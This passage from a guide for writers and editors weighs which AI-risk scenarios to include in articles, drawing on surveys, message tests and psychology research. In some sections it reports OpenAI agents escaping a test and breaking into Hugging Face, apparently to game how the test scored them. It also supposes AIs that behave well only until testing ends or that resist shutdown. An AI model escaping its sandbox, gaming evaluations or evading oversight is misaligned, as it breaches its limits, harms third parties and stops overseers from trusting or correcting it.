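If someone accidentally deletes the minus sign, the score becomes P, and the AI can raise it to 10,000 by putting every patient in the worst pain possible. The rest of the system still measures pain and plans as well as before, which makes the outcome worse. The AI also has a reason to keep the patients alive, because dead patients don't add to the score.

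An AI whose only goal is to save electricity might switch off the heating and the monitors, and many patients might die. But P is not part of its score, so it gains nothing by maximizing P. It does less harm than the AI with the missing sign, even though its goal is much further from what the programmers wanted.

A harmless version of this has happened. DiGiovanni reports that in 2019 OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. The case shows that the mistake is easy to make, but testers would probably notice before release if a powerful AI did the opposite of what they asked. They might miss it if the AI could behave well until the tests were over.

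A reversed sign is the simplest possible error, but perhaps not the most likely. Even without a typing mistake, an AI that cared about minds but misunderstood happiness could fill the world with miserable beings that it believed were happy.

Near misses are awkward to present alongside the main argument because, DiGiovanni argues, partial progress on alignment could make them more likely. He argues that it could also help cruel people control AI, while lowering the risk from AI that is indifferent to suffering. He concludes that alignment work probably doesn't reliably reduce s-risks.

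### What people believe about experience in AI systems

If computers can't feel anything, the digital labour scenario is impossible and most versions of the others would involve much less suffering. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults. Subjective experience here means having a first-person view of the world, which includes perceiving things as well as feeling pleasure and pain. The table gives the median answers.

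| Estimated chance that AI systems have subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The two groups gave surprisingly similar answers, and the median respondent in each thought that AI is more likely than not to have experiences by the end of the century. But people disagreed a lot within each group. The average chance of "never" was 29% among researchers and 37% among the public, well above the medians, because some people were nearly certain that it would never happen. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on consciousness. The survey shows that the idea is not a fringe belief, but it can't settle whether the idea is true.

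The survey also didn't ask whether AI systems would suffer. A system could experience colours, for example, but never feel pain. The respondents' attitudes give some support to the worry about mistreatment. Both groups were much less willing to protect AI systems with experiences than to protect animals, and their support for protecting these systems was closer to their support for protecting businesses.

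*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a more detailed survey, conducted in early 2025, of 67 people, many of whom study digital minds, AI or philosophy. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that somebody creates one by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. If the first one arrived by 2040, respondents expected the number to grow so quickly that within five years, on the median estimate, digital minds would together have as much capacity for happiness and suffering as a billion people. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously, so these figures may well be too high. Even so, the estimate for 2100 is slightly lower than the AI researchers' estimate.

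### How likely researchers think these outcomes are

80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. DiGiovanni says nearly the same about the worst s-risks. His agreement carries some weight because the Center on Long-Term Risk published his guide to encourage people to work on the problem and had no obvious reason to play it down. Neither source quantifies the comparison. 80,000 Hours adds that the likelihood is hard to know because so few people study the question, fewer than 50 by its count.

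Researchers in the field are also more hopeful than an outsider might expect. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) says that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering believe the long-term future will be very positive. It also says that the strongest argument for working on s-risks rests on strong moral assumptions or on how few people work on them, not on a belief that things will probably go badly. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote the guidelines partly to discourage extreme pessimism, so it had a motive to stress the optimism. But Althaus and Gloor, who helped write the guidelines, say much the same in their own essay.

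Their optimism may be about the average of all possible futures rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth +1,000 and a 99% chance of one worth −1. The average is about +9, but the future will almost certainly be slightly bad. Althaus and Gloor say in a footnote that most of the happiness they expect comes from a few unlikely futures with an enormous amount of it.

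People who think s-risks are more likely often argue from history. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour and tolerated the suffering it caused. The world killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020, so the suffering of farmed animals grew along with wealth and technology. These examples are good evidence that people will accept great suffering in others when it is profitable and the victims have no power.

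Factory farming and slavery are weaker evidence about scale. Baumann himself says that factory farming is too small to count as an s-risk, which would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Slavery is also mixed evidence, since every country eventually made it illegal. Abolition took far too long, but it suggests that people can correct such a wrong unless somebody has locked in the values that permit it.

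Althaus and Gloor also argue that s-risks could come about by many routes, so the total probability may be fairly high even if each route is unlikely. Twenty independent routes with a 0.5% chance each would give a total of nearly 10%, but with a 0.01% chance each the total would be only 0.2%, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The routes also aren't independent. Several need digital minds, and nearly all need a civilisation that has spread far beyond Earth or runs an enormous number of computers. Without such a civilisation, most of them couldn't happen.

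However, there is no direct evidence for s-risks, and very few people or machines would aim to cause suffering. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that the future will tend towards happiness because nearly everyone tries to be happy and avoid pain. That seems a fair reason to expect agential s-risks to be rare. It is less reassuring about suffering caused as a side effect, because farmed hens also try to avoid pain and still suffer.

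Recent surveys don't provide a probability for s-risks. Of the people who answered Caviola and Saad's question about the overall welfare of digital minds, 20% expected more suffering than happiness, while the median answer was slightly positive. The 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability, so multiplying it by the 65% chance of digital minds doesn't give a 13% chance of an s-risk. The question also covered only the first ten years, and respondents could expect slightly more suffering than happiness without expecting suffering on an astronomical scale.

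Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. One was harm to AI systems, but the harm scale had no category for it. Experts were instructed to adapt the category for human and civil rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about this rather than a judgement that the risk was unimportant. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main chart. A low rating from this study is therefore not evidence that experts dismiss the subject. The study's headline finding, that every risk has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, also cannot be applied to suffering among digital minds, because the scale defined catastrophe by things such as a million human deaths or the collapse of democracy.

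### Which versions need a suffering-focused ethic

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, much more weight than creating happiness. In its strictest forms, no amount of happiness for some can make up for agony in others. Most people don't hold such a strict view, and a reader who suspects that concern about s-risks depends on it may dismiss all of these risks.

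Readers only have to think that suffering is bad to agree that an s-risk would be terrible. They also don't need unusual ethical views to agree that a future in which nearly every life is unbearable would be worse than an empty one. For s-risks involving digital minds, they also have to accept that pain in a computer matters as much as pain in a body, or at least matters a lot. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, both researchers and the public were divided on whether to protect the welfare of AI systems for its own sake.

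Moral views differ most about futures that contain both happiness and suffering. Althaus and Gloor describe the disagreement in terms of an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone whose rate is 10 to 1 will think that future well worth having, but someone whose rate is 1,000 to 1 will think its suffering outweighs its happiness. The second person has more reason to improve the future than to make it longer. Althaus and Gloor still urge people who focus on suffering to cooperate with those trying to make sure humanity survives, and they do not conclude that someone with such a high rate should welcome extinction.

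S-risks are thought to be less likely than extinction, so putting them first needs a further argument. One argument can come from a suffering-focused ethic. Another is the practical claim that one more person can achieve a lot because so few people work on the problem. Someone with ordinary values could accept the second argument, but 80,000 Hours agrees that the field is neglected and still puts extinction first.

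Knutsson argues from the ethics of risk instead. He compares two drivers who speed through a town and put pedestrians in danger. The first is taking a badly injured person to hospital, and the second only wants to give somebody a more intense pleasure. Most people would excuse the first and condemn the second, even if the danger to pedestrians were the same. Knutsson thinks it is wrong in the same way to risk extreme suffering for some beings, without their consent, so that others can enjoy a benefit that relieves nothing bad. One could accept this without any general theory that suffering outweighs happiness, although Knutsson doubts that happiness has positive value at all. His argument works best against plans to fill space with new happy beings. It is weaker against efforts to keep the eight billion people now alive from being killed, because those efforts are more like the drive to the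 hospital.

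## Deciding whether a scenario belongs in the piece

A scenario can be plausible and frightening and still do nothing for a particular article. A short piece has room for the main argument and perhaps one other idea, and a weak claim can make readers think less of the strong ones beside it, an effect called dilution. A writer can decide whether to include a scenario by asking five questions in this order:

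1. What should the reader believe or do afterwards?
2. Which step of the main argument does the scenario support?
3. Does this reader already accept that step?
4. Is there room to explain the scenario?
5. Would a nearer example do the same work?

### Working through the questions

The article's aim comes first because some aims don't require a catastrophe scenario. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard messages about AI risk and considered six policies, including government testing. In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. An article whose only aim is to win support for a law requiring companies to test AI models before release could therefore leave catastrophe out. But an article meant to help readers understand why some AI researchers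 are frightened has to give their reasons.

"Raising awareness" is too vague an aim to help with the other questions. It is better to write down the sentence a reader should be able to say to a friend the next day, such as "they don't know how to control it, and we might not get a second try".

For the second question, it helps to imagine what the reader would object to, since most objections are aimed at one step.

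| The reader's objection | Step in doubt | Scenario that could help | Nearer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is really building that." | One | None needed | Companies' own statements of their aims |
| "Engineers will make it do what they want." | Two | A near miss, in which a small mistake has terrible results | OpenAI's agents escaping from a test in July 2026 |
| "If it goes wrong, we'll fix it." | Three | Gradual disempowerment or permanent dictatorship | Cane toads in Australia |
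| "Someone else will build it anyway." | Four | None | The 1963 treaty in which rival powers gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere |

Suffering among digital minds isn't in the table because it describes how bad an outcome could be, which is not one of the four steps. If someone doubts that AI will escape human control, hearing that the result might involve torture gives them no new reason to believe it will. Permanent dictatorship can illustrate step three, but only if the writer adds that the AI in that scenario does what its owners want.

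A scenario wastes space if it supports a step in the argument that readers already accept. Subscribers to a technology magazine know that companies are trying to build superintelligence, but readers of a local paper may not. Writers who have followed the subject for years are bad at guessing what their readers accept. Asking three or four people from the intended audience what they would object to takes an hour and will often change the decision about whether to include the scenario.

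A writer can judge whether there is room for a scenario by counting the claims needed to explain it. Gradual disempowerment takes at least three, covering why people have influence now, how they could lose it and why they might not get it back. With two 20-word sentences per claim, the explanation takes 120 words, about a sixth of a 700-word article. Suffering among digital minds takes more, because the writer also has to explain why anyone thinks a computer could feel pain and how likely the outcome is.

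A scenario that is easy to tell isn't necessarily worth the space. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

A nearer example is one that has already happened or that readers know from their own lives. If one supports the same step, it is usually the better choice, because it takes less explaining and a sceptic can check it. There are plenty for steps one and two, but not for step three, because humanity has never permanently lost control of anything as important as its own future. A writer can use an analogy for step three, such as the cane toads that Australian officials released in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little about the beetles and spread across the north of the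 country, and nobody has been able to remove them. But a reader can fairly object that toads are too different from software, so an unfamiliar scenario is most likely to be worth including when the writer needs to illustrate permanence.

### What people say would move them

The best-known evidence for nearer examples is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They tested 18 messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

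Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Forcing people to choose is useful because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

The method can't show how much better the winning message is at changing minds or behaviour. Suppose the message about jobs would get 12 people in a hundred to sign a petition and the message about extinction would get 11. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would lose almost every comparison despite working almost as well. People are also guessing about their own behaviour. In the study's focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts some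 doubt on the claim that jobs mobilise people best.

With three messages per theme, one bad line can also pull down a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that the average would have been about zero without it. The study offers three reasons why extinction does poorly, though it acknowledges that nobody has tested them directly for AI: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience of the danger. The fieldwork also took place before the incidents and resignations of summer 2026. The result suited the organisations behind the study, which want to build a public movement around everyday harms.

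Another survey from the same month, Travis M.'s *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about each of 16 things from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Concentration of power was fifth, handing more and more control to AI seventh, superintelligence 13th and suffering by AI last. The order in the middle is unreliable because many of the scores were too close to separate. But authoritarian control scored clearly higher than superintelligence, so a writer who introduces permanent dictatorship may be starting from a stronger fear than one who starts with the main argument, though readers would still need to learn that the dictatorship might never end.

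Half the participants in that survey read only a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference that could be due to chance. With about 200 people in each group, the survey could have missed a modest effect. Still, a writer shouldn't assume that explaining a danger at greater length will make people worry about it more.

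Both surveys measured what people find compelling or worrying, not whether an argument changes their minds. Tests of persuasion are rarer and messier. AI Impacts ran one, a small poll described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, and called the first results very confusing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

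Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups that summer, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen, showing their reactions from moment to moment. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with policies.

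The first-round script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The second-round script told the story of Hugging Face instead. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers then stopped sounding like scaremongering to them.

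The difference makes sense because listeners can believe a warning from the head of a company only if they trust someone who is selling the product. Some people took even a safety researcher's warning in September as marketing. A break-in, however, has already happened, and other people have investigated it.

But this is weak evidence about how much the story helped. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. Other changes between the rounds could also have made participants more receptive. The second script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better. Engagious recommends its order of topics but doesn't report trying another, so the order may not matter. It also sells message testing and is presenting what it calls a "compelling narrative"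 for safety rules, so it has a reason to report success.

The incident supports step two, because OpenAI's agents did something the company didn't want and hadn't prevented. It doesn't support step three, because people were still in charge afterwards. Nor was it an attempt to take over the world. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. A writer who uses the story therefore has to add permanence separately:

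> In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. People could still step in, but nobody knows whether they could stop a far more capable system.

### Nobody seems to have tested messages about suffering risks

There appears to be no published experiment on how reading about suffering risks affects people's view of AI risk in general. The nearest evidence is Travis M.'s survey, in which AI suffering ranked last of 16 worries. Its average score was clearly below all the others and the only one below 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The survey's longer description of AI suffering was close to an s-risk, with millions or billions of AIs suffering while they did work that would take a human thousands or millions of years.

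Travis M. suggests that people may think AI suffering is impossible, or may not care about it even if it is real. Disbelief probably isn't the whole explanation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI was already sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences. The median guess was that sentient AI would arrive within five years, and 38% supported legal rights for it.

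In the same survey, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and almost as many, 63%, wanted to ban AI that is smarter than humans. People may therefore want the ban on sentient AI to protect themselves, and may not share a writer's concern about digital suffering.

Without a direct test, the case for leaving suffering risks out of short general pieces is mostly that they don't support any step of the main argument and take the most explaining. Low public concern isn't a reason to avoid the subject altogether. A writer who wants people to think about digital minds has to write about them, and may see the low concern as a reason to do so.

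### Do extreme scenarios distract from present harms?

Many critics think writers shouldn't publish these scenarios at all, because AI is already hurting people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make this case in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers about existential risk from AI. They found that the papers often treat AI as an independent agent and contain almost nothing about who owns it, who pays for it or where its chips come from. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so any attention given to one imagined future is taken from another problem. Critics would rather discuss problems such as the power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

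They also argue that talk of extinction has already influenced politics. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, and critics complained that such bills steered American debate towards imaginary threats. AI companies may benefit too, since saying that their own product might escape control attracts attention.

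Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

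As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could be chance once the researchers allowed for how many tests they had run. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

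One result did look like distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger June experiment, readers of those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

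These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about present harms. They don't address Bareis's complaint about institutions, though. A participant can rate every danger on a list highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an afternoon it spends on superintelligence can't be spent on other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

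*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at those wider effects, including critics' claim that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms. The paper concedes that a text could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, discusses only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. A writer can easily avoid the last of these by deleting sentences like "forget deepfakes, the real danger is superintelligence".

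Bareis and colleagues give examples of politicians who took extinction seriously, but they don't measure what those politicians neglected as a result. SB 1047 is also a poor example of distraction, because its safety tests and liability rules are among the measures that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes to promote by talking about harm to children. A test for one danger may not detect another, but campaigns about extinction and campaigns about harm to children would often seek similar laws.

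A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in response why people shouldn't care about both current and future risks and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one such connection, arguing that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Bales makes a similar point about interacting harms.

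This objection applies to some scenarios more than others. Bareis and colleagues count machine consciousness among the speculative ideas that weaken the debate, so they would probably object most to a scenario about suffering among digital minds. A scenario about a few people using AI to take power starts from a concern the critics already have, the power of large companies. An editor who expects such critics among the readers can also check whether the writer has stated who owns and runs the AI, a question taken from the review.

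### Winning support for the wrong remedy

Some people who are worried about extinction complain that readers who are persuaded by an article that AI will take their jobs may ask for retraining, better unemployment benefits or a tax on automation. These may be good policies, but none of them stops a company from building an AI that it can't control.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* raises this problem itself. Campaigns about present harms could end with age limits or parental controls on chatbots, which might reassure the public without giving governments any real power to oversee AI. Companies might also dismiss the campaigns as a moral panic. The hoped-for result is audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, which a government could adopt after one scandal and later use against other dangers. The paper compares this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became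 a single environmental cause, but it doesn't claim that AI will follow the same path.

Focus group participants who weren't worried about catastrophe still supported the specific policies that Engagious described, and conservatives preferred specific policies to "more regulation" in general. So a writer can start with jobs and then name a remedy that also helps with loss of control. But people who approve of a policy in a focus group might not vote for it.

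One of the six policies was a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. It would be useful with today's systems, but perhaps not with a system that can resist shutdown. A reader who concludes that a switch solves the problem has unknowingly rejected step three. Before recommending a remedy, a writer should ask whether it would still help if all four steps were true.

Jobs do lead naturally to gradual disempowerment, because losing work is an early stage of that scenario:

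> If companies and governments no longer need your work, you lose both your wages and the power to make them listen by refusing to work.

This scenario starts with something people already worry about and leads them to the idea of permanence, for which familiar examples are hardest to find. It also suggests that retraining would not be enough, because retraining helps only while employers still need people. Nobody seems to have tested the scenario on readers, so it may not work, but these are reasons to try it.

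### An opinion piece, a video and a course

A 700-word newspaper opinion piece might try to win support for compulsory testing before companies release powerful models. Its readers may well know that experts are worried, but not why. The Hugging Face incident can support step two in about 50 words. For step three, the toads would take another 40 or so, while gradual disempowerment would take at least 120. The writer should probably cut gradual disempowerment to one sentence or leave it out, and should leave out suffering risks entirely. If the piece were instead responding to a new surveillance law, permanent dictatorship would be the subject, so the writer would need to explain it properly and could drop most of the main argument.

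A 40-minute video has far more room. At 150 words a minute, the script is about 6,000 words, so 120 words on a scenario would take up only 2% of it, and the film could spend ten minutes on one. If the aim is for viewers to understand how control could be lost for good, gradual disempowerment is a good choice because the film can follow a single office as its staff hand over one task after another until nobody there can take the work back. Many viewers will stop watching early, so the main argument should come before the story. Digital minds would need several minutes, including time to explain how unsure researchers are. If the director can't spare that time, it is better to leave the subject out, because a 20-second aside about tortured software is the part that people are most likely to clip and share.

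An introductory course of eight weekly classes usually aims instead to help students judge the arguments for themselves. A scenario can then be worth studying even if it doesn't support the main argument. A class on suffering risks can start with the definitions, then cover the mechanisms and ask why researchers think the worst outcomes are less likely than extinction. In the first class, the teacher can ask students which steps they already accept. The teacher can also set Bareis's review alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments so that students use evidence when they argue about distraction. The main argument should still come first, since students who meet digital minds in week one have nothing to compare them with.

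## What vivid detail and extra scenarios do to the argument

When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected that it was too vague. He supported reducing the risk and was willing to work on it himself. But he wrote in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that such a warning was bound to cause alarm, so the people behind it should explain what worried them. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, respected some of the scientists who had signed, but a week after the statement he wrote a letter called *Existential Risk?*, subtitled "I Don't Get It!"

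The obvious way to answer both men is to describe a mechanism. A reader who wonders how a computer program could hurt anybody may need only one believable example, such as a program that pays people over the internet to do physical work for it. But the writer shouldn't present that example as the agreed view. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Its introduction to their answers says there is no consensus on whether or how extinction might happen.

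A detailed story can also move the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that made people care more about an issue. Its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. No AI takeover has happened, so readers are more likely to think of *The Terminator*.

### Each added step makes a story less likely

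Suppose an AI has already escaped its makers' control, and a writer describes what happens next. The AI copies itself to other computers, earns money, pays a laboratory to make a virus, and releases it. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance of happening, so it is unlikely even though each step is likely. Adding another detail can't raise that probability, because whenever the longer story comes true, the shorter one does too.

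The probability of a catastrophe stays the same, because the other 76% includes futures in which the AI succeeds some other way. The story weakens the writer's argument only if readers mistake it for the claim.

Sceptics often calculate in this way. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because it depends on dubious assumptions, the AI would have to overcome many physical limits, and researchers would have several chances to step in. That is a fair criticism of any single story, but almost anything looks improbable if you list enough steps and ignore the alternatives. To get in through your kitchen window, a burglar has to choose your street, come when you are out and notice that the window is open. Multiplying those chances may give a low probability for that route, but you would still need a lock on the front door.

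The main argument is also a chain of steps, and a critic can fairly multiply their probabilities because the conclusion requires every step.

### Several routes may add less than they seem to

Advocates often prefer to combine several routes to catastrophe, as Althaus and Gloor do for s-risks. If five independent routes each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

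The result depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. Each route in this table still has a 5% chance, but the total varies by a factor of five.

| How the five routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 5% |
| All five need AI to escape control, which has a 10% chance; each then has a 50% chance, independent of the others | Just under 10% |
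| They are fully independent | About 23% |
| No two of them can happen together | 25% |

Stories about AI takeover mostly resemble the second row. An engineered virus, sabotaged power stations and an army of robots are different ways to die, but in these stories they all require an AI that people can't control. A sixth route of this kind would raise the total by less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with almost four if the routes were independent. Halving the chance that AI escapes control would halve the total, whereas blocking one route would barely change it. So a writer with 100 words to spare will usually do better explaining why control is difficult than describing another way to die.

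Permanent dictatorship may add more to the overall chance of catastrophe than another AI takeover scenario would. It requires AI that obeys, so better control of AI could make dictatorship more likely while making a takeover less likely.

### Why a longer story feels more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

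Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. They asked 119 others to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still gave the longer one a higher rating. The mistake was less common among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% of whom made it.

Their experiments on forecasts are closer to AI scenarios. In 1982 they asked 245 students about the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. Professional analysts did no better. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them analysts, estimated the chance of a complete break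 in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, either alone or together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events.

This doesn't prove that the detail misled anyone. Each analyst saw only one version, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a cause that hadn't occurred to the others, which could make their estimate more accurate. Likewise, a reader who can't think of any way for AI to cause a catastrophe might have good reason to worry more after reading about one.

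Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability. People tend to think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A plan to keep AI under control could fail in many ways, so a reader who has just finished a gripping story may overestimate the chance that its events will happen and still underestimate the general danger.

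Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, recommends caution about detailed predictions in his post *Conjunction Fallacy*. He asks readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Years later, he used a detailed scenario himself when he co-wrote a book with a long story about how AI kills everyone.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but didn't change their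 predictions of the team's record. Also asking students to explain the outcome made no difference.

An election result is easy to picture, and that ease may matter a lot. In 1985, Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made students think they were less likely to catch it. A reader who tries and fails to picture a computer in pain might likewise think such pain is less likely.

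Lists can change estimates too. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) describes how "unpacking" a category into particular cases can make it seem more likely. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen American had died of natural causes at 58% on average. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate. An advocate who lists ways AI could cause disaster can therefore raise readers' estimates, and a sceptic who lists ways people could prevent it can lower them, even if neither offers new evidence.

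But the examples in the list have to be typical. Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that people could give a lower estimate for a category if the cases named were untypical, for example if "disease" became "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". So a few strange scenarios might make catastrophe seem less likely than giving no examples would.

### Where to put the vivid details

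Vivid writing probably persuades people slightly better than plain writing on average, though psychologists have disagreed about this for decades. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. For attitudes, this means that a randomly chosen reader of a vivid message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of a plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference.

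The true effect may be smaller. The effect on attitudes falls to 0.17 when the most extreme results are excluded. Blondé and Girandola also had to leave out studies that found no significant effect and didn't publish the figures, which probably makes the average too high. Most participants were students, and many of the messages were advertisements. Vividness also changed attitudes less when the topic was unpleasant, as human extinction is.

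In some experiments vividness backfired. Frey and Eagly (1993) used a message arguing that airlines shouldn't publicise terrorist threats, because publicity would give the terrorists what they wanted. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs", and it persuaded people less than the plain one when they were free to pay attention to other things. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, suggest this happened because anyone who pictures a foaming martyr on their flight will want the airline to warn them.

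Smith and Shaffer tested this idea by comparing images that fit an argument with images that don't. In their first experiment, 45 students read advice about smoking, drinking and weight. One version warned that alcohol slows reactions and causes "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Another said alcohol slows them "to a snail's pace", which makes readers think of snails. Students remembered an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with fitting images, compared with 4.2 from either the other vivid version or a plain one.

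In the second experiment, 288 students read strong or weak arguments about the terrorist threats and gave their opinion on a nine-point scale. With fitting images, strong arguments scored 2.6 points higher than weak ones. The gap was 2.1 points in the plain version and only 1.2 with images that didn't fit, so students who saw those images were worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Fitting images didn't make up for a weak argument, so a writer can't substitute vivid detail for reasons.

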